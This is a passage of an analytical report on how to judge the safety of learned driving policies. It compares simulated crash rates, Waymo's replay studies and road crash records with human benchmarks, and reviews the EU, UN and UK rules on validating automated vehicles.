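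The validation in Part II covers the number, type and location of crashes in the Michigan model. A comparison of braking before impact, like the one for CrashSim, would test whether the Michigan model's inattentive drivers notice danger as late as real ones do and then brake as hard.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Researchers can also reconstruct real crashes in simulation and replace one of the drivers with the policy, which requires neither a traffic model nor a national crash rate. Waymo's 2021 paper *Replaying real life* applies this method to fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Waymo excluded crashes outside the conditions in which its cars operated, which left 72. In some of these it could replace either driver, so it ran 91 simulations.

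| Driver that Waymo's system replaced | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | Avoided all crashes |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | Avoided 82%, made 10% less severe, left 8% unchanged |

In the unchanged cases, another car hit Waymo's from behind while it was stopped or driving at a constant speed.

The first row mostly shows that the system obeys speed limits, stops at red lights and gives way. Waymo itself had warned against relying on this in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which takes it as given that its system avoids errors such as drunk or distracted driving, but calls this "not, standing alone, a sufficient measure" of safety.

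The second row is more informative because it tests responses to mistakes that people really made. But the study has no control group. It includes only cases in which a human driver crashed, so the human success rate is zero. Another ordinary driver in the same position might also have avoided many of these crashes by looking up a second earlier or driving a little more slowly.

The choice of crashes also matters, since fatal crashes in one suburb are a poor sample of crashes in general. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) warns that synthetic crashes built only from crash databases can distort a safety assessment, and that other methods tend to generate too few severe crashes. It combines both approaches to represent the full range of severity.

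### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Waymo's next study, *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), describes a control, which is a computer model of a driver who always watches the road and is never drunk or sleepy. No one always drives this way, so the model sets a higher standard than the average driver.

The model's response time depends on the situation. A response begins when events contradict what the driver expected, for example when the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. If the conflict develops slowly, surprise builds slowly and the response comes later. Waymo argues that laboratory tests with a fixed signal, such as a brake light, overestimate response times in fast-moving conflicts and underestimate them in slow ones. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 m in half a second, so an error that long can change whether the simulated driver crashes.

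Waymo ran the model in the responder's position in the Chandler crashes, using only the simulations in which a conflict still arose.

| Driver | Crashes avoided | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive human model | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's system | 75% | 93% |

The attentive model avoided well over half of the crashes, so attention alone is enough for much of the success in such a replay. Waymo's lead over the model is also less certain than it appears from the percentages, because the comparison covered few crashes. The earlier study had 39 responder simulations, and with so few, a rate of exactly 62.5% is possible only if the number of crashes is a multiple of eight. The comparison therefore covered at most 32 crashes, and Waymo's system avoided between one and four more than the model.

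This type of test matches events and exposure by design. If hᵢ is the human model's probability of crashing in scenario i, pᵢ the policy's, and fᵢ the natural frequency of the scenario, the policy's relative crash rate is

(f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ) / (f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … + fₙhₙ).

Dividing the policy's simulated crash rate by that of a simulated human driver cancels any error that doubles all the scenario frequencies. It also cancels the national crash rate if both simulated rates were scaled to it. The ratio still depends on the relative frequencies of the scenarios, and a scenario missing from the list is treated as having a frequency of zero. The ratio also depends on how accurate the human model is. If the model reacts half a second later than real drivers do, the policy looks safer relative to humans than it is.

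The 2026 Michigan study includes a newer test of this kind, covering 14 driving skills in 783 cases. The researchers grade most cases by how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a crash, compared with recorded human driving. In the high-risk cases, the car has to respond more strongly than people did in about 99% of the recordings. They leave out cases where no response could prevent the crash. They also compare near misses with two reference drivers, one who brakes at once and one who takes 1.5 seconds to react. That fixed delay is simpler than Waymo's model and open to Waymo's objection.

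Autoware passed all the cases for six of the 14 skills. It avoided a collision in all 36 cut-ins, but hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs in which someone stepped into the road away from a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues don't report how often a model of a human driver would crash in the same cases, so these results show specific weaknesses but not whether a person would do better.

### Crashes that only the policy would have

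Crash reconstructions and lists of known conflicts start from situations that were dangerous for human drivers, so they can miss situations where a policy crashes but people rarely do.

A replay of human crashes does not include the new crashes a policy would cause. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes in 83 million km, about the national rate, and a policy would avoid 90 of them. In the replay, the policy would look ten times as safe. But if it also had a fault that caused one new crash every 500,000 km, it would have about 166 new crashes over the same distance, for a total of about 176, well above the human 100.

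Tests in continuous traffic can find such faults because the policy drives whole routes and its own driving leads it into difficult situations. In the Michigan test, Autoware sometimes froze in a roundabout after planning a path around a car that had edged in front of it. The researchers reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. At a junction, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because it predicted that another car would run a red light. It also failed to yield in roundabouts when it had right of way but another driver was clearly not going to stop, which led to several crashes.

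The danger of a sudden stop depends on whether the cars behind brake in time. The simulated drivers learned from recordings of human traffic, in which people seldom stop in a junction for no visible reason. Their reactions to a policy's odd behaviour are therefore largely extrapolated, even if their overall crash rate exactly matches that of human drivers.

A related weakness of importance sampling is that it can miss crashes in situations that people find easy. The Michigan software estimates which manoeuvres are dangerous by using a model of human driving in place of the tested policy, so it concentrates the test on situations that are difficult for people. In the earlier example, the policy had an estimated 0.05 crashes per million episodes, all after dangerous cut-ins. Suppose it also crashes in one ordinary episode in a million because of a fault that human drivers don't share. Its true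 rate is then 1.05 per million, 21 times the estimate, but a test of 10,000 episodes has only a 1% chance of including one of these extra crashes. If one did occur, its weight would be about 1, and the estimate would jump to about 100 per million. A single test will therefore nearly always underestimate this policy's crash rate, although the method is still unbiased because the rare overestimates are large enough to balance the underestimates on average.

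Running many unaltered episodes would reduce this risk. By the rule of three, 3 million episodes without an unexpected crash would rule out a rate above one per million with 95% confidence. The Autoware test took 936 hours for about 3,500 laps, and at that pace 3 million episodes would take around 90 years. The small networks used in self-play run much faster, so such a test may be practical for them if the calibrated traffic can run at a similar speed.

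Researchers should also compare the kinds of crash, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless cars and human drivers. A larger share of one type does not necessarily mean a new danger. If a policy cuts total crashes by 80% but rear-end crashes by only 50%, the rear-end share rises to 2.5 times its former level even though those crashes are half as frequent. Researchers therefore need each type's rate per mile as well as its share.

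## What do the crash records of driverless cars on public roads add?

Driverless cars on public roads encounter real people and use real sensors, so comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers does not depend on a simulator. Researchers still have to compare the same kinds of crashes under similar driving conditions. They have done this most carefully for Waymo, because other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage. In a July 2026 study, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas. This result applies to Waymo's whole system, so it is weak evidence about a policy that has driven only in simulation.

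### From incident reports to crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report the crashes of their automated vehicles, including many too minor for a human driver to report. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) kept only the reports comparable with police records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, produced and paid for the study.

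After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They dropped about a quarter, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or no real crash had happened. They then read the descriptions of the other 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the 736. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

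The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years, counted per vehicle. It excludes motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet drive. Rates in the table are per million miles.

| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
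| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

People drove 222 billion miles in these areas, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes. The 95% interval puts Waymo's overall crash rate 60% to 75% below the human rate. Its two crashes in Austin are compatible with a rate there anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

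The mix of cities hardly affects the total. If human drivers had divided 50 million miles among the four areas as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

The small difference in San Francisco probably comes more from the human benchmark than from Waymo's driving. The human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo's researchers estimate the human rate on the city's surface streets at 5.86, or 8.08 when weighted to the places where Waymo drives. Waymo's rate would be 73% lower than the first figure and 81% lower than the second.

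### How much depends on the filter?

The decision about which incidents to count could have reversed the result, as the table shows for Waymo's driverless cars.

| Incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

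The first row's rate of 7.45 includes nearly every contact involving Waymo's cars. Human rates that also include unreported crashes run from 8.94 to 19.8 per million miles on surface streets, so 7.45 is not high for a count of this kind.

The filter is subjective, but Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if 139 of the 308 incidents that the researchers rejected should have counted. To check their judgements, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rejected ones. If 16% of Waymo's rejected incidents were counted, its rate would still be 44% below the human one.

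### Comparing crashes without knowing the mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Doyeon Jang, covers every company that files reports on automated driving systems (ADS), because it compares types of crash instead of crash rates. It uses a language model to sort the crash descriptions into the types that NHTSA uses in its national sample of police reports. The resulting dataset has 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, 576 of them with no driver on board.

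Jang then defined a serious crash in two ways. One definition requires an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and the other covers any crash that a reasonable person would have reported. A difference from human drivers had to appear under both definitions, and two differences did. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human crashes, at 23% to 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19% to 56%. The finding about turning crashes is less secure, because the federal data provide no direct way to check how well the language model recognized them.

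The choice of definition can also create false differences. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes looked ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. But fleet operators tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even after slight damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

For rear-end crashes, Jang used quasi-induced exposure, a method that estimates risk without mileage. It treats the vehicles that others hit as a sample of the traffic. If a group of drivers does 2% of the driving, it should make up about 2% of the cars struck from behind. If it makes up only 1% of the cars that do the striking, its members run into others half as often as average. The measure is

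number of times striking ÷ number of times struck.

Driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers as a whole is 1.

The method assumes that how often a vehicle is struck depends only on how much it drives. A car that brakes abruptly for no reason would be struck more often, which would lower its ratio without making it better at avoiding the car ahead. The mileage data of Teoh and colleagues allow a rough test. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars struck the other vehicle twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars 40% less often than they hit human-driven vehicles. There is therefore no sign of this bias, although the margin of error just includes no difference.

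### Waymo's results by severity

The newest peer-reviewed comparison is the time-of-day study by Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 and matches the human crash rates to where and when the fleet drove.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's rate compared with the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
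| Airbag deployed | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

The matching raised the human crash rates by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be between 69% and 75%, so most of the difference does not depend on the matching.

Waymo's own safety website extends the record to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Compared with human rates matched by place but not by time, it reports reductions of 82% for injury crashes, 82% for airbag crashes and 95% for crashes with a serious or fatal injury.

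The results by crash type show how much a driver's crash record still depends on other people. Human drivers would have had an estimated 404 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions over that distance, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear injury crashes, the estimate was 169, and Waymo had 88, nearly half of all its injury crashes. For Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, a journalist read the reports of 38 crashes with an airbag deployment or an alleged injury. The Waymo was standing still in 16 of them. Only one of the 38 was clearly Waymo's fault, though the journalist had only the company's account for most of them.

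### Objections to the record

Waymo supplies the mileage figures, even in the IIHS study, which took them from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers. No federal rule requires companies to report mileage. But if Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, the company would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to show a 68% reduction. Waymo also files the crash reports, although federal law requires them and NHTSA can investigate omissions.

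Reporting differences matter less for serious crashes, but they still matter. The human injury rate on Waymo's website is corrected for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA believes go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The airbag figures are not corrected for underreporting.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that addressed this with liability claims from 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles, and 86% and 90% fewer than the newest ones. The cars' age therefore explains little of the gap. Another advantage of claims data is that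 people outside Waymo decide whether to claim, but the injury figure rests on two claims, both still open at the time of the study.

Driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that 28% of serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human ones, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of this gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but empty cars probably still lower the injury figures somewhat.

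The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the fleet's advantage over sober, attentive people is probably smaller. According to a Waymo post reprinted in *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), 53% of the injury crashes that the fleet avoided over 127 million miles would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

The record is still too short to compare rates of fatal crashes. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is still only about six. Waymo accepts that it cannot yet make a meaningful comparison for fatal crashes alone.

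### A record of whole systems

One driverless fleet's good crash record does not show that another fleet is safe, even in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark and Cruise's crashed significantly more often, although both companies had real sensors, test drivers and years of development.

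A policy from a self-play paper differs from Waymo's system much more than Cruise's system did. The policy only decides how to steer and accelerate. Waymo's cars also have sensors, software that interprets the sensor data, and staff whom a car can contact for help in a confusing situation. They drive on roads that the company has mapped in advance, which analysts in Quartz (2026) raised as a limit. In Phoenix in 2020, they did not operate driverless in heavy rain or dust storms.

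Waymo's staged release also affected its crash record. In Phoenix, it drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with trained operators who could take over, but only 65,000 miles without them from January 2019 to September 2020. Waymo also tests new software in simulation before release, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 test scenarios. The public record therefore covers only software that had passed these checks. Nobody has published how much each part of the system contributes to the low crash rate, so researchers cannot credit the driving policy alone.

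### Did simulation predict the road record?

No developer seems to have published a study comparing a driving system's simulated crash rate with its crash rate on the road. In 2020, Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that it estimates collision rates in "simulated deployments" and compares them with human benchmarks. Checking those estimates against later driving would give the most direct evidence on whether simulated crash rates can be trusted.

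*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) is the closest thing to a public forecast. Whenever a test driver had taken over, the Waymo researchers simulated what the software would have done instead. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded position, they added a model of how that person would have reacted. More than 99.9% of these simulations ended without contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, and the cars also had 18 real ones. Five of the simulated contacts and three of the real ones were serious enough to set off an airbag.

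Those eight crashes in about 6.2 million miles give a rate of 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles. Waymo's website now reports 0.30 for its driverless cars in Phoenix and 1.32 for human drivers there. Used as a forecast, the 2020 result would have predicted about the same rate for Waymo as for human drivers, but Waymo's later rate was 77% lower than theirs. The simulation may have overestimated the crash rate, or the software may have improved since the 2019 version used in the forecast. The service area also changed. The public figures don't show which of these explain the difference.

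For the 2022 paper on collision avoidance, Waymo's researchers checked whether their scenario set already contained situations similar to the simulated collisions that followed a test driver's intervention. It mostly contained them when another road user had started the conflict. This is evidence that the set covers the right kinds of danger, but not that the simulator gets their frequency right. In one case in the same paper, a new software release drove more cautiously than the old one, braking where the old one had passed close by, yet had more simulated contacts.

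## What would have to be shown before a learned driver could be called safe?

A low simulated crash rate is only the start of an argument that a learned driver is safe. The argument needs six claims, each supported by its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The simulator's crash rate is precise | The number of events, the distance driven and a confidence interval |
| The events match a human outcome | One definition for both drivers, such as impacts hard enough to set off an airbag |
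| The simulated driving matches the operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive | A written description of that domain, with results for each kind of road and condition |
| The simulator's predictions hold in reality | Forecasts made in advance and then checked on test tracks and public roads |
| The complete vehicle meets the standard | Tests with the real sensors, computers and brakes, and with any remote staff |
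| Driving on public roads confirms the result | Crash and near-miss rates from the fleet, compared with the forecast |

The argument fails if any of its six claims is false. If each claim had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 53%.

### Where the chain stops for GIGAFLOW

GIGAFLOW's figure of 3 million km between incidents would support the first claim if the paper also gave the number of incidents, which the Apple team could supply. The evidence for the second claim is also incomplete, but the mismatch between simulated incidents and police-reported crashes mostly makes the policy look worse.

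The argument fails at the third claim because the paper names no real place, range of speeds or weather in which a vehicle would use the policy. That leaves nothing to compare the simulated towns with. Better reporting would not fix this, because the long test left out pedestrians, cyclists, darkness and rain, which nearly any urban service would encounter.

There is no evidence for the last three claims. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that an operational system would need much closer modelling of sensing and perception, and they suggest combining self-play with simulated camera images. Their conclusion that GIGAFLOW provides robust traffic simulation does not depend on those three claims. Concluding that the policy drives more safely than a person would require all six.

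### How engineers judge a simulator

The European Union has detailed rules on when simulated results count as evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, and one part of it deals with the credibility of simulation. The manufacturer has to write a "simulation handbook" that documents the following work:

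- **Verification** checks that the software correctly calculates what its designers intended. Engineers test the code, estimate rounding and other numerical errors, and search a wide range of inputs for unrealistic behaviour. The Apple team did some of this when it traced off-road events to tiny gaps in its maps.
- **Sensitivity analysis** changes the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the result most. In a self-play simulator, these might include tyre grip, the number of decisions per second and the share of careless drivers.
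- **Validation** compares the simulator with reality. Engineers can run the same manoeuvre on a track and in simulation, then compare positions, speeds and the moment when braking begins.
- **Uncertainty analysis** estimates the errors in the data, the parameters and the structure of the model, and calculates how far they could shift the result. If the possible shift is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin.

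In an invented example, a simulated car brakes from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² and stops after 16.1 m, one metre short of a parked van. On the track, the real car manages only 5.5 m/s², so it needs 17.5 m and would hit the van at about 8 km/h. A test that only counts collisions would wrongly pass the simulated car because of an 8% error in the brake model, so the test should require a margin of at least 1.4 m.

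If the simulator has random elements, the manufacturer must also be able to repeat a run exactly. An assessor can then examine a particular crash instead of relying on a summary.

The regulation gives no general figure for how closely simulation must match reality, so the manufacturer proposes and justifies a tolerance. The approval authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests, but it cannot overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its own staff's expertise.

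Simulated vehicles are also easier to validate than simulated people. Engineers can repeat a braking test fifty times on a track, but they cannot produce genuine lapses of attention in surrounding drivers on demand. The behaviour of those inattentive drivers affects a simulated crash rate more than the precision of the brake model does. Traffic models calibrated to match real crash totals address part of this problem.

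### What European approval requires

Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer may use simulation for approval but may not rely on it alone. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where they apply to the vehicle's domain. The tests include roundabouts, crossing pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that cut in.

For some situations, the regulation defines which collisions the vehicle must avoid. When another vehicle cuts in, the test uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The automated vehicle has to avoid a crash if this time is longer than

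v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the delay before braking begins and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. For a vehicle with belted passengers, the values are 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 13 m. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

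A formula like this could replace some of the personal judgement in reviews of simulated collisions. The Apple team blamed 104 of its policy's Waymax collisions on the simulated traffic. If a physical limit were fixed before the test, anyone could check which of the cut-ins in those collisions left enough room to brake.

The formula also shows why the complete vehicle needs testing. In GIGAFLOW's long test, the policy made 15 decisions per second, so up to 0.07 seconds could pass before it responded to a new event. That would leave only about 0.03 of the assumed 0.1 seconds for the sensors to detect the other vehicle and the computer to process the data. At the training rate of 3.3 decisions per second, the wait for the next decision could be as long as 0.3 seconds, three times the assumed total.

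Another rule covers dangerous driving that does not cause a collision. A vehicle that turns into or across traffic that has right of way should not normally force that traffic to slow down. If dense traffic makes this unavoidable, the other driver must still have 1.5 seconds to react and must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². The University of Tartu's policy, which often went first when coming from a side road, could be tested against this rule even though its staged encounters produced no collisions.

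After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and submit a yearly safety report. The yearly report must show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale, so road data can show that a simulated crash rate was wrong.

A simulator's crash forecast could fail quickly on the road. Suppose the forecast is one police-reported crash per 3 million km, but the vehicle actually crashes as often as the average American vehicle, about once every 466,000 km. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would cover 1.4 million km in 70 days and have three such crashes on average. If the forecast were right, the chance of three or more would be only about 1%.

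The EU still limits the number of driverless vehicles on its roads. Since 2022, it has let manufacturers register up to 1,500 of each type per year under a small-series scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift that limit with automated valet parking, in which vehicles drive at no more than 30 km/h. These vehicles must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path, a stricter rule than the one for cut-ins at higher speeds.

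### The new UN rules

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, known as WP.29, adopted two closely related sets of rules on automated driving systems. Countries are meant to write the first, Global Technical Regulation 26, into their own laws. The second, UN Regulation 185, belongs to an older agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 will take effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

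The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation did not prescribe a single performance figure. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. A developer therefore cannot win approval just by achieving a crash rate below one per 829,000 km.

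Manufacturers may use simulated evidence, but they must show that it is credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists simulators, track tests and road tests among the methods whose credibility manufacturers must demonstrate. UN News (2026) describes the criteria for virtual testing tools as strict.

The details are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of regulatory documents, lists a guidance document from November 2026 and plans for further work on credibility and testing. Japan has proposed a review of systems in which one AI model handles the whole task from perception to decisions, because it is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of a crash. A self-play policy that receives lists of objects covers only part of that task, but its decisions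 are just as hard to explain.

The same index describes European research on near misses, which could show a problem before there are enough crashes to measure a rate. The researchers tested simple warning signs on recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This measure is useful for monitoring a fleet, but recognising a crash in progress is not enough by itself to predict the number of crashes per mile.

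The United States takes part in the global regulation but has not committed to adopting all of it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides how much to incorporate and can decline if it states its reasons. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they should not be taken as definitive validation of the technology.

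### Two industry standards

UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is a guide to building and assessing a safety case. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a fixed list of driving tests. A developer that relies on simulation has to argue that the simulator is accurate enough for that use, and an assessor can reject the argument. GIGAFLOW's result could be evidence in such a case about one component, alongside evidence about sensors, hardware failures, maintenance and everything else that could cause harm.

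ISO 34502, published in 2022, uses scenarios instead. Engineers identify reasonably foreseeable dangers, such as another car cutting in, and vary the speeds and distances to see which collisions the vehicle prevents. Simulation suits this well because it can run thousands of combinations. But the result is a pass or fail for each scenario, not a crash rate. The standard applies to motorways and similar roads, so it does not cover towns like GIGAFLOW's.

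Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan consider both standards too focused on the vehicle and its faults. They also test in continuous traffic, because a learned driver may fail in routine situations that nobody thought to list. They cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test limited to rare emergencies would therefore miss many crashes. This doesn't mean that ordinary driving is especially dangerous for these vehicles, since most of their driving is ordinary.

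### Safe compared with whom?

The average human crash rate is the easiest standard to calculate, but drunk, tired and distracted drivers raise it. Suppose they do 5% of the driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else. If careful drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45. A policy with a rate of 1.2 would crash 17% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than a careful one.

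Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also be designed to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

The UN rules also refer to a competent and careful driver, but they do not define this driver numerically. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarizes a British proposal that mentions two ways to apply the idea. A manufacturer can compare its system with a model of a good driver, as Waymo did with its attentive human model, or describe how a good driver behaves and test for that. A related amendment in the same document would not presume that any one method is better and would let manufacturers combine them. Two companies could therefore both claim to match a careful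 driver while meaning quite different things.

Whether "absence of unreasonable risk" is a third standard depends on how it is defined. The European Commission considers a risk unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which makes the standard a comparison with human driving within the automated vehicle's own domain. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology.

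The regulation suggests one possible criterion of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At that rate, 3,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would cause about one death a year. Driving in the US results in roughly one death per 3 million hours, assuming an average speed of 50 km/h, so the suggested limit is about a third of the US rate.

A limit of one death per 10 million hours favours slow vehicles because it allows them more deaths per kilometre. It allows one death per 200 million km at 20 km/h, but only one per billion km at 100 km/h. GIGAFLOW's policy, with about 153,000 hours between incidents, would meet the limit only if no more than one incident in 65 killed someone. Nobody can check this, because the long test didn't measure how severe the incidents were.

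### The case for and against an average-based test

The main argument for using the human average as the standard is that it represents how people would otherwise drive. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads. If automated vehicles did half of the driving and were only 10% safer than the drivers they replaced, they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Banning them until they were nearly perfect would allow those deaths to continue.

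*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared releasing automated vehicles once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of the scenarios they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. One reason is that the vehicles in the model improved faster once they were on the road.

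Safety researcher Philip Koopman has argued for years that a better average is not enough to call a driver safe, partly because a lower total can hide harm shifted from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and automated vehicles would kill 40 of each. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but deaths would double among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the vehicles.

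The EU regulation addresses part of this problem by forbidding systems from prioritizing passengers' protection over that of people outside the vehicle, or from weighting lives by personal characteristics. But a vehicle could comply and still kill more pedestrians than human drivers do, for example because its sensors detect people on foot poorly at night. Preventing that would require a separate limit on pedestrian deaths.

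Koopman also objects to excusing negligence with statistics. With the law professor William Widen, he has argued that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human one. A person who runs a red light and injures someone cannot avoid liability by pointing to years of safe driving. On this view, a company whose vehicle makes an error that no attentive person would make should not be able to avoid liability by citing its fleet's average safety record.

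A crash total doesn't include how a vehicle behaves after the impact, which can be important. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged the person about 20 feet. This counts as one crash, just as it would have if the car had stayed still. Most people would expect a human driver who knew that someone was under the car not to move it.

The reply about the harm of waiting is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the vehicles are safer than human drivers. Nobody knows this about a policy tested only in simulation. Suppose a policy matches the human crash rate in the simulator, but its true rate is equally likely to be three times the human rate or a third of it. Its expected rate is (3 + 1/3) / 2, or 1.67 times the human rate, so an immediate large-scale release would increase the expected number of crashes.

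A gradual release addresses much of the disagreement. A small fleet, at first with people ready to take over, can provide the missing evidence while limiting the harm if the forecast is wrong. The average human crash rate is then a sensible minimum standard, since a vehicle that crashes more often than the people it replaces offers little safety benefit. There should also be separate limits on crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, and tests of situations that any attentive driver would handle, to catch failures that an average can hide.

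### What to report next to a human crash rate

Most papers on learned driving policies make no claim that a vehicle is ready for the road, and they do not need a full safety case. If they cite a human crash rate, though, readers need enough information to judge the comparison:

- **Distance and time driven.** Give the totals for the whole test, without parked vehicles, and say how long each episode lasted.
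- **Number of events.** Give the count and a 95% interval, and say whether it refers to crashes or to vehicles in crashes.
- **Crash definition.** Count collisions separately from road departures, and choose the human rate whose definition comes closest.
- **Severity.** Report the range of impact speeds, with collisions involving pedestrians and cyclists listed separately.
- **Driving speeds.** Give the average and the range, since an average of 20 km/h could describe steady driving in a town or long waits between fast stretches.
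- **Road types and conditions.** Say how far the policy drove on each type of road, in what light and weather, and whether it had trained on the same maps.
- **Traffic model.** Describe what controlled the other road users and how cautious they were, and repeat the test with some careless ones.
- **Excluded collisions.** Fix the rule for exclusions before the test, and publish the result with and without them.
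- **Human driving under the same rule.** Run recorded human drives through the same collision check. For invented maps without recordings, volunteers in a driving simulator could provide a small sample.

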